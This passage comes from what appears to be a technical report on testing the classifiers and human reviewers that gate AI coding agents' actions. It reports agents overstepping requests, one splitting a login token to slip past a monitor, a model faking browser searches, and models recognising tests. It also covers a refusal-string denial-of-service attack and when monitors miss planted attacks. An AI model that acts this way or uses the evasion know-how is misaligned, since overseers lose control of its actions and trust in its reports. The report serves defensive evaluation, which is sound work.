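A gateway may block a canary only because it recognises that particular canary. Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated the behaviour of spyware, lost its value as a test for this reason. According to AMTSO, vendors wrote patterns to detect Spycar's own files, so a product could pass without being able to detect the behaviour. A developer could do the same with a gateway's canaries. A classifier could also learn to recognise canaries by accident, for example by learning that requests from a customer named "Test" are always forbidden. Giving canaries ordinary-looking names and identifiers makes this less likely.

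Attackers can misuse a canary that is publicly known. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made Claude refuse whenever it appeared in the input, so that they could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into a document or web page could halt an application that read it. Every later request failed too, because the string stayed in the conversation history. clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes an automated agent that stopped each time it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where someone had left the string. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

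Even an unrecognised canary tests very little of the gateway's judgement. In a year, the shop's script would send 8,760 requests for $5,000 on each route, but blocking them all would show only that the gateway can handle that one scenario. It would not show whether the gateway would stop a customer who talks the agent into 25 separate refunds of $199. A blatant canary also doesn't test whether the gateway misreads consent, which caused most of auto mode's known misses.

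### Use on live agent gateways

There is little published evidence from canaries on live agent gateways. Arpashree's guide sets out a procedure but reports no results. The clearest account of a fault found this way is an anecdote from a small vendor about its own product.

AgenticRail's *Security Hardening* describes a rule-based gate that the company has probed every morning since March 25, 2026, with two scenarios drawn at random from a pool of ten. On May 3, the gate allowed a probe containing a type of text header that can carry hidden instructions. The rule against such headers looked for an ordinary line break, but requests reach the gate with each line break written as two other characters, so the rule had never matched anything. AgenticRail fixed it the same day. Canaries are good at finding this kind of fault, where a rule exists and appears to be running but doesn't work.

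The account is incomplete, because none of the ten scenarios that AgenticRail lists tests for these headers. If a scenario that did had been in the pool from the start, there would be only about a one in 6,000 chance that it wasn't drawn in the first 39 days, so either the probe or the rule was probably new. Drawing only two of the ten scenarios each morning also delays detection. A rule that only one scenario tests would stay broken for four and a half days on average, compared with half a day if the company ran all ten every morning.

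## Synthetic incidents planted in agent traffic

Synthetic incident injection can test a gateway's judgement, which canaries are too obvious to do. Testers plant an invented dangerous action in a real agent session and check whether the gateway catches it. This keeps the realistic background of live traffic while giving testers a known correct verdict.

### How to plant an incident

Suppose a tester has a recording of a session in which a developer asked an agent to find out why a nightly test was failing. The agent read some logs, edited a script and, at step 30, restarted the test server. The tester copies the session up to step 29 and rewrites step 30 so that the agent restarts the live server that customers use. The tester then sends this version to a copy of the gateway and records the verdict. Calls that this copy permits are never executed, so allowing the restart does no damage. The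 miss rate is the share of planted actions that the gateway allows across many such sessions.

The tester can also add a dangerous action between two of the agent's real actions. Either way, the session has to end at the planted action, because the rest of the recording shows an agent that never took it.

Someone must check each planted action against the whole conversation. If the developer said an hour earlier that the agent could restart any server, the gateway is right to allow a planted restart. The tester should also submit the original step that the planted action replaced. If the gateway blocks both versions, it may be reacting to something else in the session.

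A planted action tests only detection if testers hand it straight to the classifier. Inserting it where the agent's calls normally arrive also tests coverage, because it then has to pass through the rules that decide which calls the classifier checks.

A scenario written from scratch contains only what its author thought of, which is often a short conversation centred on the danger. Real sessions include hours of unrelated commands, half-finished requests and earlier approvals. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had mistaken something like this for consent, and a tester would struggle to invent such remarks in the variety that users produce. Planting an incident in a real session also avoids simulated tools, which strongly affected what the agents did in AmPermBench. But because the tester writes the action, the result does not show how often an agent would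 attempt it or what the agent would do after a block.

### Apollo Research's pilot on auto mode

In 2026 Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models and the systems that monitor them, tried the method on auto mode in a two-week pilot. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, using three datasets that covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommended fixes, and kept a separate set of attacks to itself.

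Anthropic repaired the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on the held-out attacks. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

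The held-out set was needed to check whether Anthropic had only patched the particular attacks it was shown. If that set also started at a 12% miss rate, auto mode newly caught about 6% of its attacks and newly missed about 1.8%, leaving a miss rate of about 7.8%. That is close to the combined figure, so the fix seems to have worked nearly as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones.

Some verdicts would have changed even without a repair, because a language model can judge the same action differently on two occasions. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, but new catches outnumbered new misses by about three to one. How likely chance is to produce such a split depends on the number of attacks, which Anthropic did not publish. With 200 held-out attacks, there would be about 12 new catches and 4 new misses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that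 favourable about 4% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, chance would be very unlikely to produce a three-to-one split. Anthropic also gave no false block rate for the repaired classifier, so readers cannot tell whether it blocks more harmless actions than before.

Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and made them "more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted". In March, however, the classifier missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of generated data thefts, so real dangerous actions may not be easier to catch than Apollo's attacks.

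Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists injection into real sessions as one of three kinds of test in the campaign, and raises the question of when a gateway should step in, which affects scoring. A gateway can block a risky change when an agent makes it, or later, when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early interrupts more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. If a tester plants the risky change and ends the session there, a gateway designed to block publication will appear to have missed the attack. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which step the gateway must stop.

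### Whether planted faults predict real ones

Software engineers have planted faults in programs for over fifty years to find out how good their tests are. Harlan Mills of IBM described the method in 1972. As *Software Quality* explains it, one member of a team inserts a known number of faults and the others look for faults of any kind. Mills assumed that the team would find the same share of the planted faults as of the program's own:

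planted faults found / planted faults = own faults found / own faults in total

If the team finds 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 others, the program had about 50 faults of its own, and about 10 of those remain. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to put confidence limits on such an estimate. The limits account for chance in which faults the team found, but they still assume the planted faults are as easy to find as the real ones.

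The same calculation could estimate how many dangerous actions a gateway has missed. Suppose it blocked 83 real dangerous actions in a year and catches 93% of planted ones. If it catches real ones at the same rate, there were about 89, and it missed 6. If it catches only 83% of real ones, there were 100, and it missed 17. A ten-point difference between the planted and real detection rates can therefore make the operator's estimate of misses too low by a factor of nearly three.

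*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested such assumptions on 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran on average before failing. Both planted and original errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, which gave some support to Mills's assumption. But errors of the same type varied a lot in how hard they were to find, so a few examples could not represent a type. Planted errors occasionally corrected original ones, although the method assumes that errors do not affect each other.

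Later researchers mostly used software to plant bugs. A mutation tool makes small changes to a program by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement. Each changed copy is called a mutant, and a set of tests' mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults in a program from the European Space Agency. Across 5,000 random sets of 100 tests, a set detected on average 75% of the mutants and 77% of the 38 real faults. They also examined seven smaller programs in which people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. In these programs, the average detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for the handmade faults than for the mutants. The people who planted the faults had discarded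 38% of their candidates as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard, which probably explains part of the difference.

Fixed rules therefore came closer to real faults than experienced engineers did, although only one of the eight programs had real faults to compare with. A later replication used a different mutation tool on the same program and found only a weak correlation, according to Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

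Just and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the test that developers had written to expose it and checked whether adding that test caught any additional mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed better mutation rules. The remaining 17% did not resemble any mutant a simple rule could produce, mostly because the programmer had chosen the wrong approach to the whole task. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults.

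Researchers dispute how strong that tendency is. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found that mutation scores correlate only weakly with real fault detection once the number of tests is controlled for. Yet among test sets of the same size, those with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen ones. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) describe substantial confusion about whether and how to control for the number of tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) still calls the mutation score a contested proxy. It separates its absolute scores from comparisons that hold the mutants and the number of tests constant, because the objection affects the two very differently.

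For gateways, these studies support using planted incidents to find weaknesses and compare versions, as Apollo and Anthropic did, but give less support to treating the score as the miss rate on real actions. Most of the planted incidents behind a score may also be unlike any real incident. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults*, only about 10% of 32,002 mutants closely matched any of 144 real faults, as judged by which tests failed and why.

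### Artificial events, limited imagination and recognised tests

A planted action may stand out because it doesn't fit its session. It might use a file the agent never opened, or follow a different naming style. A gateway could then block it because of the mismatch, much as detectors in the 1990s could pick out simulated attacks by their packet counters.

A planted action has to be consistent with whatever the gateway reads. Auto mode's classifier mainly reads the user's messages and the agent's calls. Since Anthropic's repairs, it also receives some facts about the environment. For example, it checks the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. A tester who plants such a command has to supply a matching state, or the classifier will judge a situation that could not have occurred.

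To measure this effect, the tester can plant harmless actions the same way as the dangerous ones. If the gateway blocks 5% of the planted harmless actions but only 0.4% of ordinary ones, it is reacting to signs of tampering, and its measured detection rate on the planted dangerous actions is probably overstated.

Testers also plant only the incidents they can imagine. In Just and colleagues' study, 17% of real faults matched no mutant, and few of those came down to one wrong detail. Planted incidents may miss similar cases. A single planted action cannot represent a danger spread over many steps, such as when OpenAI's agent split a login token into two harmless-looking pieces. Testers can plant a whole sequence instead, but someone has to think of it first. Incident reports help them think of cases. A program could also follow rules to change one element of harmless actions from real sessions,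 such as the owner of a job or the destination of a file, and people would then check which results are dangerous. This would produce some cases that no tester would have written, though only of the kinds the rules allow.

The third threat is that a model recognises the test. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals it was given. Forkast reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 version. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may only mention them less.

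In synthetic incident injection, it matters less whether the agent knows it is being tested, because the tester writes the dangerous action. But the gateway's judge is often a language model too, and it might be stricter or more lenient if it thinks the session is a test. Auto mode's classifier was probably more lenient for this reason in one of Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic and Apollo don't say in their accounts of the pilot whether the classifier could tell altered sessions from real ones.

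### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has measured how much the use of real material reduces models' recognition of tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, which OpenAI calls production evaluations or deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. It plants nothing in the conversations. Automated graders then count how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

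Williams and colleagues measured three signs that GPT-5.2 recognized it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for thoughts about how it was being overseen.

| Sign of recognition | Purpose-built tests | Replayed conversations | Real traffic |
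|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is being tested for alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about its oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The copy classified nearly every purpose-built test as a test, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. It classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. Planted incidents have the same realistic background, but the dangerous action is unusual and could reveal the test, so the 5.12% may not apply to them.

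Agents are harder to replay, because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the recording. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents. A second model then tried to tell a real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had the original session, the project's code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

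Because nobody chooses the misbehaviour in advance, OpenAI can use the replays to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then check the forecast after release. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the same rates as the previous model. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but occurred at a rate of 35.2.

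To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Neither the model nor the conversations had changed, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay system. The replay system caused most of the largest errors. A gateway tester can run a similar check before planting incidents, by sending unaltered recordings through the test copy and comparing its verdicts with those of the live gateway. If the two disagree on 3% of ordinary calls, and that is more than the classifier's randomness explains, the copy is missing something the live gateway has.

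A tester could also use replays to collect dangerous actions that an agent proposes unprompted, and pass them to the gateway without running them. These actions would be more realistic than planted ones but as rare as they are in live traffic. At one dangerous action per 100,000 calls, collecting 52 would take about 5.2 million replayed calls. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correct for the uneven sampling.

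### Anchoring planted results to real cases

Even a few real cases can show how far to trust results from planted ones. Suppose a company has collected 40 real dangerous actions by its agents, none of which its developers used to tune the gateway. The company sorts them into three types and plants 300 synthetic actions of each type in recorded sessions.

| Type of dangerous action | Real cases | Share of real cases | Miss rate on planted actions |
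|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the request | 24 | 60% | 10% |
| Exposing data | 10 | 25% | 4% |
| Using credentials meant for another task | 6 | 15% | 6% |

The unweighted average of the three miss rates is 6.7%. Weighting each type's rate by its share of the real cases, as in the formula for a mix of attacks, gives 7.9%. The weights correct for planting too many actions of some types, but not for planted actions that are easier to catch than real ones of the same type.

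To measure that difference, the company writes a planted counterpart for each of the 40 real actions. Each counterpart has the same type and severity as the real action and a similarly worded user request, but it sits in a different real session. The gateway judges all 80 actions. Suppose it misses both actions in one pair, only the real action in six pairs, and only the planted one in two, for a total of 7 real actions and 3 planted ones missed.

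The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 24. Adding it to the weighted rate gives a corrected miss rate of about 18%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 32%. The 40 real cases alone give 17.5%, with an interval of 9% to 32%. So the 900 planted actions do not make the estimate of the real miss rate more precise, but they are still useful for comparing versions of the gateway.

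The more closely planted actions match real ones in how the gateway treats them, the more they add to the estimate. Suppose instead that the gateway missed six planted actions and the real counterpart of each, and that its verdicts differed on only one pair. The gap would then be 2.5 points, and the interval for the corrected miss rate would be about 11 points wide, less than half as wide as with the real cases alone.

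The company should publish the weighted rate, the gap and its interval together, because 7.9% alone would make the gateway look about twice as good as it does on the real cases. The correction also depends on how the company found the real cases. If nobody noticed the subtlest dangerous actions, they are missing from both the weights and the pairs.

Anthropic's published figures are not enough to make this kind of correction for auto mode. The 17% miss rate from March comes from real overeager actions and the 5.7% from synthetic data theft, so the gap between them reflects both the use of synthetic cases and the different kind of danger. The 7% from the Apollo pilot comes from a later version of the classifier and a different mix of attacks. Planting overeager actions matched to Anthropic's 52 real ones, and running both sets through the same version of the classifier, would separate these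 effects. Newly collected real cases would be a better basis for comparison than the existing ones, which Anthropic used for tuning.

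## Planted incidents and human reviewers

A gateway that escalates nine dangerous actions out of ten still stops very few of them if the user approves nearly everything. Operators can measure how well users review requests by planting dangerous actions among them and counting how many the users refuse.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People searching for something that seldom appears are more likely to miss it when it does. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, with an artificial baggage-screening task. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did.

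Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted 50 cancer cases in the normal work of a breast-screening clinic over nine months. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the clinic's readers missed 30% of them, but readers missed only 12% of the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. The effect can be even larger for very rare targets. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

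A person can miss a target because it looks too much like everything else, or because they demand too much evidence before raising an alarm. Suppose a reviewer gives each action a suspicion score, and dangerous actions score two standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. If the reviewer refuses everything above the midpoint between the two averages, they catch 84% of dangerous actions and refuse 16% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers those rates to 50% and about 2%, although the reviewer is just as good at telling the two kinds of action apart.

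When targets are rare, the main effect is to raise people's threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, measured against the variation between people, but their ability to recognise a target did not change consistently. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

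If reviewers miss rare targets because their threshold for reporting one is too high, planting more targets should lower it. In one experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people screened 1,000 images at 2% prevalence, with ten short blocks at 50% prevalence mixed in. They missed targets no more often at 2% than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms. The benefit of such a block wears off within a few dozen images.

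Chen and Howe tested a steadier supply of planted targets. Volunteers looked for faint shapes that were present in 4% of the images, and planted targets raised that share to 44%. Compared with a system in which two people read every image, the volunteers found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the first of two experiments, they also took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, up from 13.5. Only 13 or 14 volunteers did the initial screening in each experiment, so a moderate gain could have gone unnoticed.

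The type of incident operators plant also matters. In earlier work that Chen and Howe review, frequently showing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer tool, but showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, planting file deletions may do little to keep a reviewer alert to data theft.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone does not show that they are careless. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.999%. Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires prompts that they should refuse.

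In a 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could never run, so approving it did no damage.

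The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
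| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, or six of 116. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Multiplying separately measured miss rates would thus exaggerate how much a human reviewer adds to this gate.

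The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could plausibly explain the drop, but Anthropic does not say how it chose the position of the planted prompt. Unless the position was random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest from the start.

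The study could have underestimated how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Developers with access to a company's live database would probably take more care. But the study could also have overestimated people, because the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the planted commands were blatant, which made them easier to spot than a command that deletes the wrong colleague's files.

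The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an overeager agent's own commands. The classifier mostly errs by misjudging whether the user consented, and a command swapped in from outside has less connection to the user's request. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of Anthropic's real overeager actions and 70.3% of the dangerous actions that auto mode checked in AmPermBench. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the 89% catch rate depends heavily on which ones it chose, however many testers saw them.

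Anthropic makes auto mode and published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The study is more convincing as evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard than as a measure of how well auto mode works. Even if developers with something at stake were four times as likely as these testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still approve almost half of the dangerous commands.

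### Other evidence on approval habits

Research from outside Anthropic supports the finding about people. In an experiment by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Yan also let some participants write their own rules about which consequences to allow, and these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

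People who are careful in one part of their work may not be careful with approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than developers who knew of none. This may be because developers who use agents more encounter more problems and also approve more requests. The sample was not representative, and the results are self-reported.

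Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time available. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

A company could use planted prompts to measure its own reviewers rather than rely on these studies. It would have to test each kind of prompt separately. Anthropic's testers saw ordinary permission prompts, most of which are harmless, whereas some gateways escalate only actions that a classifier has already flagged. Although the experiment did not test this, a person who seldom sees a prompt, and sees a specific warning with each one, may refuse much more than 13.6% of dangerous actions.

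### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have been testing people with planted incidents the longest. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a prohibited item. The system immediately shows them whether the item was planted, and if it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image. If they miss a planted item, the system alerts them.

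The system exposes screeners to threats more often, which should counteract the prevalence effect. It also gives them feedback on their performance, which they almost never get from real threats, and scores each screener by the share of planted items they detect. Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a threshold need extra training.

The largest study of these scores is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system planted an item in 2.9% of bags.

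Buser and colleagues first examined whether a screener's score reflects ability or just which images the screener got. They randomly divided each screener's results into two halves, calculated the detection rate in each half, and measured how closely the halves agreed across all screeners. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners, so at a reliability of 0.7, the remaining 30% comes from chance.

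More images make a score more reliable. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

This formula, called the Spearman–Brown prediction, closely matched the airport's data. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person being tested. By the formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 takes almost 390.

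The number of images needed to measure screeners reliably increased as their scores improved. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth half-year. When almost all screeners detect nearly all the planted items, their scores differ too little to distinguish them well. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. They could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored images.

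### Do planted images predict real detection?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting edited images. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry real prohibited items through security. They report 1,184 tests in the abstract and analysis but 1,194 in the sample description, a difference too small to matter here.

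Screeners with better scores on planted images also found more of the real items. Each additional standard deviation in score multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by 1.46 according to the paper's results table, or 1.48 according to its text. The average detection rate in covert tests was 79%. From that average, a screener scoring one standard deviation higher would be expected to find about 85%, and one scoring one standard deviation lower about 72%. The analysis controlled for item type, checkpoint, X-ray machine and test difficulty.

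This link is useful for comparing screeners, but scores on planted images overstate how many real threats they find. Detection rates were higher for planted images than in covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% to detect 90% of real threats.

Earlier, Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another. Each screener typically takes only a few covert tests, so chance strongly affects individual results, and a real but modest link could easily go undetected in a small data set. Buser and colleagues had more tests, but their results come from a single airport.

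Another reason for doubt is that some planted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their airport. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they estimated that 34% showed either a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation. For example, a bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems were much more common when the item was among loose objects in a tray (65% of images) than when it was in a bag (8%).

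These problems with realism matter less than their frequency suggests. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched the same 600 images, mixed with images without threats. Items lying at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to detect, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on planted images would rise from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. This estimate leaves out the effect of implausible hiding places, so it does not fully correct for the lack of realism.

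### From baggage to agent actions

The airport results suggest that a company needs about 100 planted events per reviewer to roughly separate strong reviewers from weak ones. If a reviewer handles 40 escalated actions a day and 2.9% of them are planted, reaching 100 takes about 86 working days, or roughly four months. A developer who answers only a few prompts a day might never see enough.

The company can measure a whole team much sooner. Ten such reviewers see 100 planted actions in under two weeks. If they refuse 80, the 95% interval for the team's detection rate is about 71% to 87%, provided the results are independent. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, similarly recommend pooling data before analysis and using a large, representative library of threats.

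The share of planted actions also affects what the score means, because a reviewer who sees danger in 3% of requests will probably be more alert than one who sees it in 0.01%. If the company runs drills for a month, records a good detection rate and then stops, reviewers may catch a smaller share of dangerous actions afterwards. The score describes everyday performance only if the company keeps running drills at a similar frequency.

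Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right makes the prevalence effect larger, probably because most of the messages confirm that there was nothing to find. Praising reviewers for each harmless action they approve might therefore make them less watchful. Telling them only about planted actions, as Chen and Howe did in their experiments, avoids this constant confirmation. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from summaries given after a block of images, but all of that evidence came from one publication.

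Planted agent actions should be neither too easy nor too hard to judge. Reviewers will soon catch every command that wipes an entire disk, and an action that even the company's security staff cannot agree on is not a useful test. The planted set should include actions that are wrong only because of something earlier in the conversation, such as deleting a branch the user had asked to keep. Reviewers have to see that conversation, or the test measures the prompt's design rather than their judgement.

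The comparison with airports has limits. A screener searches an image for a shape, and a gun is prohibited whoever owns the bag. A reviewer of agent actions reads text and has to work out whether the user wanted a particular command, which takes longer and depends on knowledge of the project. In most of the experiments on prevalence, targets also appeared in 2% to 5% of images, which is probably far higher than the share of dangerous actions among an agent's requests.

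The jobs differ too. Screeners are trained and certified, and at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, they usually changed position about every 20 minutes. A developer answering a permission prompt is busy with other work and wants the agent to continue. The airport results therefore apply better to a security team that reviews escalated actions full time than to developers who approve requests from their own agents.

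Buser and colleagues also could not measure how often airport screeners stopped harmless bags by mistake, because the system did not separate those mistakes from other reasons for searching a bag. As with an automated check, a gateway operator needs this measurement for human reviewers, so it should plant harmless requests too and count how many the reviewers refuse.

A company may plant an incident by changing only the text of a prompt on a live system, as Anthropic did in its study. The reviewer then needs to see the real request that the planted one replaced, as screeners inspect a bag again without the planted item. Otherwise, approving the planted text could also approve a real command that nobody had read.

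Covert tests would still be necessary. At airports, they also cover hand searches and pat-downs, which planted images cannot test. For a gateway, the equivalent is a canary action that reaches the reviewers without warning. It tests whether the gateway escalates the action, whether the right person receives it, and whether the reviewer's refusal stops it.

### Whether frequent drills cause fatigue

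Planted actions give reviewers more alerts, which could tire them. But airport screeners saw an average of 345 planted images per half-year, almost two a day, and their average detection rate still rose over the four years. Familiarity with the images could have hidden some effect of fatigue.

Many companies run comparable drills for phishing, fraudulent email that tries to get people to open a harmful link or reveal a password. They send employees harmless imitations and record who falls for them. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), more than 1,300 employees received over 13,000 test emails in a year, with immediate feedback. The share of test emails that succeeded fell by 52% within six to eight months.

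About 70% of the employees who fell for one email did not fall for another, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Someone with a constant 7% chance of falling for each email would have a 70% chance of avoiding the next five. The drop in the overall rate is better evidence, but it could partly reflect employees learning to recognise the company's tests.

According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), some other trials of these drills found that employees fell for fewer emails after training, some found no change and some found an increase. The trials are hard to compare because their conditions and employees differed. In recent trials that found an improvement, most participants had not read the training material, so the reminder that a test might come at any time may have helped more than the lesson.

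The type of training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 trial by Jensen and colleagues that compared extra training in rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training. Of the people trained in rules, 13.4% responded to a test email, compared with 7.5% of those trained in mindfulness. Teaching reviewers to pause before they approve an action might therefore work better than giving them a longer list of dangerous commands. However, the trial studied email, and approval prompts arrive much more often.

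These results don't show how many drills are too many for someone who reviews agent actions. The employees in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* each received about ten test emails a year, whereas a reviewer who sees one planted action a day gets more than 200 a year. The company could find out by giving similar teams different rates of planted actions and comparing their detection rates, refusals of harmless requests and review times.

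Reviewers may also start to assume that every alarming request is a drill. Suppose one in 480 of the actions a gateway escalates is really dangerous, as in the earlier example with a million calls a day, and the company plants drills at the airport's rate of 2.9%. Reviewers would then see about 14 planted dangerous actions for each real one. A reviewer who assumed that a dangerous action was a test would usually be right, and might refuse it without reporting it or checking what else the agent had done. To prevent this, the company can wait to reveal a drill until the reviewer has completed every step that a real incident would require.

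## Continuous red-teaming by adapting attackers

A planted incident stays the same however the gateway responds, but a real attacker who gets blocked can change the attack and try again. Red-teamers do the same with the owner's permission. They use the result of each attempt to plan the next, so their attacks come to fit the defence they face.

### Fixed attacks and adapting attackers

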